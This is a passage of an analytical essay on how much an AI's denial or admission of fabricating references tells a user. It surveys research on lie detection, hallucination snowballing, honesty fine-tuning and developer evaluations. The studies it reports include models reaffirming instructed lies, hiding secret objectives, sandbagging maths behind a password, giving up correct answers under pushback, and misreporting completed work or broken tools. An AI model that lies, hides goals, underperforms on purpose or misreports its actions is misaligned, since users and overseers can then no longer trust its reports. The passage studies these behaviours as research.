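With a ratio as low as 1.09, a denial barely changes the initial estimate of accuracy, which varies widely with the kind of content. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of responses containing a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and 31.8% of responses were correct in every bibliographic detail. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find the work in any of four indexes, even after manual review.

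Models invent the names of software packages much less often. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names mentioned by five recent models did not exist, depending on the model. The lowest rate, from Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly matched the lowest in an earlier study of 2024 models.

If 65% of a model's biomedical references are real, a denial with the illustrative ratio of 1.09 raises the probability that a given reference is real to about 67%. If 95% of its package names are real, a denial with the same ratio raises the probability for a given name to 95.4%. Knowing what kind of content the model produced is far more useful here than asking the model about it.

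### Standing by a lie

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) measured how often some older models stand by a false answer. The researchers selected questions that a model normally answered correctly, then got it to answer them falsely, either by telling it to lie or by training it on false answers. After each lie they asked 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?" and "Are you lying?", and reset the conversation between questions so that one reply could not influence the next.

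GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time on every dataset. When the prompt included examples of private reasoning before each lie, the figure was above 90%. It never admitted lying when the researchers asked "Did you just lie?"

Two versions of GPT-3, an older model, were trained to lie in answer to questions that the original model could answer correctly. The version trained only on single questions with false answers reaffirmed 47% of its lies. The other version's training dialogues also included a follow-up question and a reply that stood by the lie, and it reaffirmed 100%. Training on examples of how to reply to "Are you sure?" was enough to make the reply useless for telling whether an answer was true.

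These are rates for false answers only, so they don't give a likelihood ratio by themselves. They do set a ceiling on it. A model can't stand by more than 100% of its true answers, so

$$LR \le \frac{1}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{invented})}.$$

If GPT-3.5 stands by 80% of its false answers, it is at most 1.25 times as likely to stand by a true answer as a false one. A denial can then raise the probability that a reference is correct from 0.80 to at most 0.83. For the version of GPT-3 that always reaffirmed its answers, the ratio is at most 1, so a denial can't raise the probability at all.

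Instructed lies differ from ordinary fabrications in ways that could move these rates in either direction. The instruction to lie is still in the prompt when the follow-up question arrives, which could lead the model to keep lying. But the model also demonstrably has the right answer available, which it usually doesn't when it invents a court case.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found that asking a model unrelated questions detects its lies better than asking about the lies. They asked 48 yes-or-no questions, some of them nonsense ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"), and trained a simple classifier on the answers. The classifier separated GPT-3.5's lies from its truthful answers almost perfectly. In role-playing scenarios where the model had a motive to lie but had not been told to, such as selling dogs with health problems, the classifier's AUC was 0.76.

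This wouldn't have helped Schwartz much, though. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the classifier still rated the model as unlikely to be lying. Its scores also closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. So the classifier seems to detect whether a model is disposed to lie, and it could give a good rating to a model that vouches for an invented case without lying.

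### Mistakes that a model can recognise elsewhere

A model may also stand by a false claim because of what it has already written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three types of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out: whether a number is prime, whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Each type had 500 questions.

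GPT-4 and ChatGPT almost always began with "Yes" or "No" before working out the answer, and then justified what they had written. GPT-4 was right 16.6% of the time and ChatGPT 39.9%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9,677. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for when an early mistake leads a model to make further mistakes that it would not otherwise make. They extracted the false claims that models had made to support their earlier mistakes, and asked the same model about each claim in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

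Those figures are limited because the researchers chose questions for which any supporting claim would be false. The correct reply to every check was "no", so a model that said "no" to everything would have scored 100%. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the share of true claims that the models accept in a new session. Even so, the ceilings are much higher than they were for GPT-3.5's instructed lies.

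| Test | False claims the model stood by | Highest possible ratio | Highest probability, starting from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, after an instructed lie | 80% or more | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 trained on lies, without follow-ups | 47% | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3 trained on lies, with follow-ups | 100% | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, own claims in a new session | 33% | 3.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4, own claims in a new session | 13% | 7.7 | 0.97 |

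The rows involve different models and different kinds of falsehood, so the table doesn't precisely measure the benefit of a new session. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and current assistants may behave differently.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering made them much more accurate, and they got every senator question right. But when they went wrong, they still usually made false claims that they could reject when asked about them separately. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to avoid a mistake, but each mistake in the reasoning can lead to more false claims.

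Yang and Jia found that models briefly treat their own wrong answers as correct, which would explain why the new session matters. A new session removes the text that makes the model more likely to agree with its earlier answer. Pasting in the old conversation would restore that text and make the same reply as likely as before.

Zhang and colleagues also chose claims that a model could check for itself. GPT-4 can work out whether 13 divides 9,677, but not whether a court case involving an airline exists. In a new session, it might only judge the name of the case plausible again.

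### Asking who wrote it

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied a question better suited to invented references. They had six GPT and Llama 2 models each suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and labelled a title invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the GPT-4 titles, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

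The researchers then compared two ways of questioning the model without access to a search engine. One was to ask directly whether the reference exists. They asked this ten times and recorded the share of "yes" answers. Because some chatbots tend to give one answer whatever the question, they also tried telling the model that the title came from a language model, or showing it other titles for comparison.

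An indirect question asks for a detail, in this case the authors' names. The researchers asked it three times in separate sessions, then had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews. Two witnesses who have agreed on a story can both say that the suspect held a gun, but their descriptions of it may not match.

The indirect question could work better because training can make a model say "yes" habitually, while invented lists of authors would match only by chance. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose a model says "yes" to an invented title 90% of the time. It will say "yes" three times in a row with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Now suppose that, when it has to invent authors, it draws from 20 equally likely lists. All three lists will match with a probability of only 1/20 × 1/20, or 0.0025.

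Agrawal and colleagues found that the models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and often recalled who wrote the real ones. They conclude that, in this sense, a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference. This is a fairly weak sense of knowing, because the inconsistency appears only when someone compares several answers, and the model may have no internal state that represents it.

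The method can also make a real paper look invented, because a model may recognise an obscure paper without remembering who wrote it and make inconsistent guesses. If the title strongly suggests one person, the model may also give the same wrong author every time, and repeating the question might not reveal the mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution of a famous paper to Karpathy could be an example.

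### Asking for a confidence level

A user could ask how confident the model is instead of asking for a yes or no. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four models "How confident are you in this answer?" and found that the models were more confident when they were fabricating. The AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so a user would do better to trust the less confident answers.

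This result may not apply to assistants in general, for several reasons. The four models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mason and Anand don't describe how they scored the stated confidence or how many answers they tested. The result could also depend on their mix of questions, which included some about made-up medical syndromes and conference talks that never happened. A small model that accepts the premise of a question about a fictional syndrome may continue as a confident medical textbook would, and we can't infer much from that about its confidence when it recalls a date incorrectly.

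Earlier work was more encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' probabilities for "true" and "false" were reasonably calibrated once the prompt included examples. Agrawal and colleagues cite Lin and others (2022) as showing that models can also express such estimates in numbers or words. But a probability read from the model's output differs from a number the model writes when asked. Post-training may teach a model to write "I'm 95% sure" as a style, just as it may teach the model to say "yes".

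Mason and Anand recommend using the spread of the model's next-token probabilities instead. They measure it with entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v^{(t)} \log p_v^{(t)}$$

Here $p_v^{(t)}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one token is certain, 1 if two are equally likely and 2 if four are. Across the four models, entropy had an AUC of 0.757.

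The figures 0.757 and 0.28 can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 0.757 measures how well entropy separated 100 answerable questions from 100 unanswerable ones, such as questions about future events or people who don't exist. An unanswerable question stayed in the second group even when the model correctly replied "I don't know", so 0.757 doesn't measure how well entropy distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

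The four models' entropies also tended to rise and fall on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand take this as a sign that the measure works across models. The correlation also suggests that entropy partly reflects features of the question that affect any model. The same doubt applied to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK).

The direction of the effect isn't clear either. One of their figures shows plausible fabrications with high entropy, as one would expect from guessing, but according to the caption of another, fabricated responses have lower entropy than genuine ones. Tests on five more models, one with 671 billion parameters, gave AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88, but didn't establish whether high or low entropy should indicate fabrication for a given kind of answer.

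Mason and Anand state that invented citations have low entropy and real ones have higher entropy. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT's guess at a volume number would show up as unusually high entropy. But both may be true, because Mason and Anand averaged entropy over a whole response. Suppose an invented citation has 20 tokens, and 18 of them are so formulaic that their entropy is 0.1, while the volume and page numbers each have an entropy of 3. The average is only 0.39, which hides the high entropy of the two guessed tokens. Measuring entropy token by token might show whether this explanation is right.

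### Is an honest answer impossible?

Mason and Anand also present a theorem that, if it applied to real models, would limit what we could learn from any denial.

1. Treat a model as a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each reply $r$ given a question $q$. The state of the world is not an input.
2. Take a question such as what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A, the study exists. In world B, neither the study nor Dr. Yamamoto does.
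3. Call the model honest if it gives the correct answer in world A with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and declines to answer in world B with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
4. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model's probabilities are the same too. The correct answer and the refusal are different replies, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But honesty in both worlds requires them to add up to at least $2(1 - \varepsilon)$.
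5. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, that is more than 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the total would be 1.8. So no such model can be honest in both worlds.

The proof is valid, and Mason and Anand confirmed it with proof-checking software. They acknowledge that the software can't show whether their definitions fit real systems, and the definition in step 1 doesn't fit very well. A model takes no direct input from the world when it answers, but its weights come from text that people wrote in that world. If Dr. Yamamoto had published a study, papers citing it might have been in the training data, and the weights would have been different. Writing $\theta(A)$ and $\theta(B)$ for the weights that training would produce in each world, honesty requires

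$$\pi_{\theta(A)}(\text{correct} \mid q) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_{\theta(B)}(\text{decline} \mid q) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

These probabilities come from two different models, so both can be close to 1. Like a language model, a printed telephone directory isn't checked against the world when someone uses it, but whether it lists a name still depends on whether that person had a telephone when it was printed. The "unknown" direction in Gemma is some evidence that language models work like this, since it was more often active for songs released after the training data ended.

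The theorem does apply when both worlds would have produced the same training text, for instance if the study came out last week or nobody ever mentioned it online. But in world A, the definition in step 3 then counts a model as dishonest for saying "I don't know" about a real study it had no way of knowing about. Most people would call that reply honest, so what the theorem rules out in these cases is closer to omniscience than to honesty.

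A denial can also meet a much lower standard than the theorem's and still be useful. If a model answered correctly about real studies 60% of the time and declined to answer about fictional ones 60% of the time, it would fail the definition for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.4, but an answer from it would still be evidence that the study was real.

Their other main theorem is about training. If a supervisor doesn't have the resources to check a reference, the reward will be the same whether the reference is real or invented, so the model can't learn from that reward to tell the two apart. However, training on references that the supervisor can check changes the same weights that the model uses for the others, and the theorem doesn't rule out that this training carries over to them.

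### Why an admission can be just as weak

When a user says they suspect a fabrication, the model may give in whether or not the suspicion is right. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on this, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate summit. Among other things, the researchers asked 15 models about common climate misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, and then disputed the models' answers.

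According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the users first introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or sceptics, which alone made no difference to accuracy. When they then objected firmly and gave counterarguments over several rounds, all 15 models changed their answers noticeably more often. In most cases where a model changed its answer, it did so after the first objection, which was as simple as "I don't think that's right."

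Press accounts disagree about how far accuracy fell. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports a fall of 31 to 35 percentage points. *Meteo e clima, le IA danno ragione agli utenti anche quando sbagliano*, in the Italian newspaper l'Adige, reports a much larger fall, from 88–96% to 31–35%.

The two accounts also differ on what the "eight out of 10" figure measures. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says models abandoned correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK applies the figure only to cases where a model changed its answer, which fits the other numbers better. If models that started at 90% accuracy had dropped eight in ten of their correct answers after one objection, their accuracy would have fallen to about 18%, lower than either account gives,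 unless they later changed many of those answers back.

Even the smaller drop makes an admission under pressure poor evidence. If accuracy fell by 33 points from 90%, the models gave up at least 37% of their correct answers. Suppose a model under similar pressure wrongly confessed to inventing 37% of its real references. Even if it also confessed to every invented one, the likelihood ratio of a confession would be at most 1/0.37, or 2.7. Starting from a 20% chance of fabrication, a confession would raise it to about 40%, so the reference would still more likely be real. (Climate facts appear in far more texts than most references do, and models may give up obscure claims even more easily.)

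When a model gives up a correct answer under challenge, it may have lost confidence in the answer rather than merely being polite. The Tom's Guide article *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure* describes a 2025 study by Google DeepMind and University College London in which a model answered a multiple-choice question and then received advice from another model. The researchers measured the first model's confidence from its internal scores for the options. Contrary advice lowered that confidence even when the advice was wrong, and lowered it more when the researchers labelled the adviser as accurate. Despite the headline, this is not evidence of lying, because a model that has lost confidence may be sincerely reporting its new estimate.

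Some models stick to a wrong answer instead of giving in, as ChatGPT's voice mode did with the letters in "seventeen". Both behaviors cause the same problem for the person asking, because the reply depends on something other than whether the claim is true. Fable 5's admission to Sánchez deserves more weight than an unsupported confession only because he could compare it with the files.

### Better ways to ask

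A neutral question such as "Does this case exist?" helps keep both rates meaningful. "You made this up, didn't you?" encourages the model to back down, and "This is a real case, right?" encourages it to agree. Telling the model that the citation came from somewhere else, as one of Agrawal and colleagues' direct questions did, may also reduce any tendency to defend its own answer.

Repeating the same direct question adds less evidence than the number of denials suggests, because the answers all come from the same weights and so aren't independent. Ten independent denials, each with the illustrative ratio of 1.09, would have a combined ratio of about 2.3 and would raise the probability that the reference is real from 0.80 to 0.90. But if the model always confirms the same 90% of invented references and always rejects the other 10%, a second denial adds nothing to the first. Repeated questions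 are more useful when the answer is open-ended, because invented details can differ in many ways from one answer to the next.

Schwartz could have opened a new conversation several times, given ChatGPT only the name *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and asked who the judges were and what the passenger had complained about. Different answers each time would have been good reason for suspicion, while matching answers would have been some reassurance, though not enough for a court filing.

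A search outside the model gives much stronger evidence than the model's own denial. Suppose, again for illustration, that a legal database finds 99% of real cases and wrongly appears to confirm 1% of invented ones. A hit then has a likelihood ratio of 99 and raises the probability that the case is real from 0.80 to more than 0.997. In Mason and Anand's tests, 75.8% of the models' responses were acceptable with no checking. Checking the 30% with the most suspicious entropy raised this to 90.2%, and choosing which responses to check by length alone raised it to 87.6%. Checking 30% at random should give about 83%, if each check corrects any error it finds, so most of the improvement came from the checking itself and the rest from using entropy to choose what to check. For citations, where entropy was misleading, Mason and Anand looked up the sources instead, which brought the total to 91.8%.

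The search has to use a reliable index. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* notes that fabricated references already circulate in the published literature, so finding a citation in another paper's bibliography doesn't prove that the work exists. A genuine reference may also fail to support the claim attached to it, and the only way to find out is to read it.

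## Training models to admit fabrication

Looking up a citation gives better evidence than asking the model about it, but many of a model's claims aren't in any index. Developers could make asking more useful by training models to admit what they invented. Much of their current training and testing has the opposite effect because it rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start with pretraining. No pattern in the text lets a model work out a stranger's birthday, so it can only remember the date or guess. They prove that a well-calibrated text predictor's error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least about as high as the share of its training examples whose facts appear only once. If 20% of the examples are birthdays mentioned only once, the model should give a wrong date at least about 20% of the time.

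A finished assistant can avoid these errors by declining to answer. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined are scored this way.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. "I don't know" still scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

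$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, and therefore when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.)

OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in the blog post accompanying its paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The last two columns below apply the proposed penalties to OpenAI's figures.

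| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors. With any penalty in the table, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher, but it would have done better still by declining every question, since it was right on only 22 of the 48 it attempted. Neither model was told about a penalty, so they might have declined more often if they had been.

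The same arithmetic applies when a user asks whether a reference is made up. Suppose 80% of a model's references are real and it can't tell which. If it always denies fabrication, it is right 80% of the time, and a test without penalties would reward it for doing so. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, a denial has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should say that it isn't sure. The penalty would stop the false assurances, but a model that says "I'm not sure" about every reference doesn't help the user find the invented ones.

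### Teaching a model to take back an answer

Other researchers train the reply to the follow-up question directly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) call their method self-report fine-tuning. They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations, two for each question. In one, the assistant answers correctly and says yes when the user asks whether the answer was true. In the other, it answers wrongly and then says its answer was false. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's replies in each conversation, so it learned to make the mistakes as well as to admit them.

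They then tested the model on long tasks with a secret instruction in its prompt, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline. The prompt also told it to keep this confidential. Afterwards, they asked whether it had a hidden objective and scored the answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of admissions that were true and $R$ is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of runs without one.

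This is a large effect for 770 simple conversations, but some of it may have come from the model becoming less likely to follow system instructions. When system and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the system instructions 61% of the time, compared with 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the admissions but was not the main cause.

The test also didn't require the model to remember guessing, because the secret instruction was still in the prompt. The training errors were similarly easy to recognise, since they concerned school facts that GPT-4.1 can state correctly. Li and colleagues did not test whether their method would get a model to admit inventing a court case that it can't recognise as invented.

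One of their follow-up experiments gives a reason for doubt. They collected hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. When they trained the model to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, most of the carry-over to hidden instructions disappeared. When they trained it to call the wrong answers true and the right ones false, in line with its apparent beliefs, much of it returned.

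So the method seems to work by teaching a model to report what it believes, which makes it hard to extend to fabrication. A developer could look up a model's citations in a legal database and train the model to admit which ones it invented. But if the model believed the invented cases were real, the training would resemble the version that lost most of its effect.

### Getting models to say what they know

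*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of methods on Anthropic's Claude models. Like *Telling FIBS*, it counts any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie. It therefore uses five settings where a model gives false or evasive answers although there is evidence that it has the right information. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when asked neutrally, but wrongly when the user mentions wanting to steal a neighbour's wifi password. In another, the researchers trained a model to follow coded instructions and to deny knowing about them.

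On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. The best training method raised this to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The training examples came from unrelated situations. In one, a car adviser instructed to play down safety problems admits that it was wrong to reassure a driver about grinding brakes. Simple prompts and training worked better than truth probes or pushing the hidden states in an "honest" direction.

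The researchers made the least progress with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. It revealed the goal 36% of the time after honesty training and 10% of the time with prompting alone. Revealing the goal depends on the model's knowledge of itself, and Wang and colleagues say they can't be sure how well it understands its goal.

They also tested whether a model could identify its own false statements. When they quoted a conversation to it and asked whether the conversation contained falsehoods, the average AUC was 0.82, and 0.88 with a model trained for honesty. Telling the model that it had written the text did not improve the result, so it may have been checking the claims as it would check anyone's, without using any special access to how it had produced them.

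False admissions were a problem in at least one setting. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do mathematics like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. After the model gave a solution, they let it continue the conversation by writing both the user's messages and its own. It said its solution was wrong in 77% of cases where the solution was wrong, but also in 40% of cases where the solution was right. An admission was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely after a wrong solution as after a right one.

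### Checking before answering

If a model doesn't recognise its inventions, encouraging it to be honest won't be enough. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) instead train models to look for signs of guessing before they commit to an answer.

Suppose a user asks who wrote a certain novel and the model names an author. A stronger model then writes a related question, perhaps about what that author is known for. The first model answers this question without seeing its original answer, then uses the new information to answer the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, it gives the user its answer, and if they conflict, it declines. The researchers trained the model on these sequences to do the whole check by itself.

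This resembles asking a model several times who wrote a paper, except that the comparison happens within a single reply. The training sequences contain many wrong answers, though, and a model trained to reproduce them might learn the errors. To prevent this, the researchers masked the wrong answers, leaving them in the text but excluding them from the training objective.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions. Refusal training, the comparison method, teaches a model to decline questions like those it previously got wrong. Scores in the last column include the penalty of 3 for each error.

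| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0% | 22.0% | 11.0 |
| Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 43.6 |
| Self-checking, without masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 50.7 |
| Self-checking, with masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 45.2 |

Self-checking removed more than half of the wrong answers while losing fairly few right ones. In this model, masking preserved more right answers but also let through more wrong ones, so whether masking is better depends on how much harm an error does. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, masking improved both figures.

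Altinisik and colleagues kept a training sequence only if the first answer was right and the check found agreement, or if the first answer was wrong and the check found a conflict. They discarded sequences where the model gave a wrong answer and then confirmed it. This kept the training signal clear, but it left out the cases where a denial is most likely to mislead. A model that repeats a fabrication when checked would pass its own check and could then sincerely deny having made anything up.

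### Remembering an invention as a fact

Ordinary post-training may create more models like that. Reasoning models often try out several claims in their chain of thought before they answer, and training usually rewards or penalises the whole sequence according to the final answer. A model might suggest that Mount Everest is in Arizona, drop the idea, and correctly name Everest as the highest mountain. The reward then reinforces the whole sequence, including the false claim about Arizona.

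Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on trivia and reading-comprehension questions. They took false claims from reasoning that had led to right answers, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and measured how often later versions of the model chose the false claim. For a false claim $h$ that the model produced at training step $p$, the memorisation score is

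$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a_j(h) - a_p(h).$$

Here $a_j(h)$ is 1 if the model at step $j$ chooses the false claim and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the last step. The score is the average rate of choosing the claim after the model produced it, minus the rate just before the training update.

The average score was 4.83 percentage points for claims in rewarded reasoning and 0.17 for claims the models had invented on questions outside the training set. The models remembered claims they had taken back in their reasoning almost as strongly as claims they had not. When the correct option was "none of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded the false claim.

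The effect is modest, and a model that chooses a false claim from a list won't necessarily state it unprompted in conversation. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, but they also found that the models became more likely to produce the rewarded claims as free text. Four or five points per claim could still add up, because between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim.

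For denials, this could mean that a claim starts as a guess and later becomes something the model remembers. A model that invents *Varghese* during training may carry some trace of having guessed. If the reward embeds the case in its weights, a later version could cite *Varghese* with the same internal signs of familiarity as a real case, and it would be sincere but wrong when it denied making the case up. This is an extrapolation, because Atmakuru and Goyal measured recall and did not ask the models where their claims came from.

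Self-report fine-tuning deliberately trains a model to give wrong answers before it admits them, which raises the question of whether the training makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on three difficult benchmarks, though the trained model had to reason step by step to match the original. Those benchmarks might not show whether it had learned the falsehoods in its training set.

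### What developers measure

Developers publish some measurements of false claims in system cards, and usually make the measurements themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers claims about both the world and the model's own actions.

To test factual accuracy, OpenAI used conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported an error. It measured how often a new model's reply contained any factual error and how often the reply repeated the reported one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. Because these conversations were unusually likely to produce errors, the rates don't show how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

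Two other tests concern the kind of claim that o3 made about its laptop. In the first, OpenAI gave the models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and looked for misleading statements in their final reports, including false claims about completed actions, available tools, checks and work still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra when both used maximum reasoning effort. In the second, OpenAI gave the models a task that required a web search and a search tool that didn't work, then counted the replies that didn't mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products.

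These are among the most relevant figures that a developer publishes, because a log can show whether such claims are true. However, the tests cover only what a model reports at the end of a task, not whether it stands by a false report when questioned. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so reading it may reveal less about why a false report occurred.

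Anthropic measures some similar things under other names. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), an "input hallucination" occurs when the model misrepresents its input, such as by claiming to have tools it lacks or inventing the contents of a missing file. Mythos Preview responded honestly to questions with false premises 80.0% of the time, versus 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's honesty rate was 95.4% on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether pressure can make a model say things it believes are false.

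A high MASK score is good evidence that a model resists pressure to lie, but a model that believed *Varghese* was real and said so would also count as honest.

### A manner of speaking

Someone might object that training on admissions only teaches a model to sound honest, so that it says "I made that up" out of habit, just as it can say "I did not" out of habit. The password-locked model seems to have done this when it disowned 40% of its correct solutions.

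The results of self-report fine-tuning are harder to explain as a learned habit of confessing. A model with only that habit would also have confessed when it had no hidden objective, and this one almost never did. When it did have one, it could give details of the objective in answer to follow-up questions. Changing which answers the model had to disown, while keeping the question and the form of reply the same, removed most of the effect.

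But the training may teach something between empty phrases and self-knowledge, by making a model more willing to disclose information it already has in a usable form, such as an instruction in its prompt or a fact about school chemistry. That would be valuable, and it would explain most of the successes above without giving the model any new ability to tell an invented citation from a remembered one. A model could also learn which topics usually call for an admission, which would be another case of causal bypass.

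Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting admissions. A model that confessed to fabricating a random half of its references would make many true confessions, but it would be equally likely to deny fabricating real and invented references, so its denials would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Researchers would at least need to measure how often the model confesses for real and invented references on the same topics, before and after the training.

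An experiment with two copies of one model would be more informative. A researcher could write 200 fictional court cases and randomly divide them into two sets. She would train copy A on articles that treat the first set as real and copy B on similar articles about the second set, then give both copies the same training in admitting errors. She would then show both copies identical conversations in which the assistant has cited all 200 cases, and ask each copy whether it made up each case.

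The wording would be the same for both copies, so only their stored knowledge would differ. If they had learned a way of talking, they should call roughly the same cases fabricated, perhaps the ones with odd names. If their admissions depended on their stored knowledge, copy A should call mostly the second set fabricated, and copy B mostly the first.

Passing would show that a copy can detect unfamiliar cases, but not that it can detect whether it was guessing when it wrote a citation. Testing that would require intervening on the hidden states, as Lindsey did with "bread". Detecting unfamiliar cases would already help a lawyer checking a brief a great deal. But it would fail for any invented case the model had absorbed during its own post-training, because the model would treat that case as familiar.
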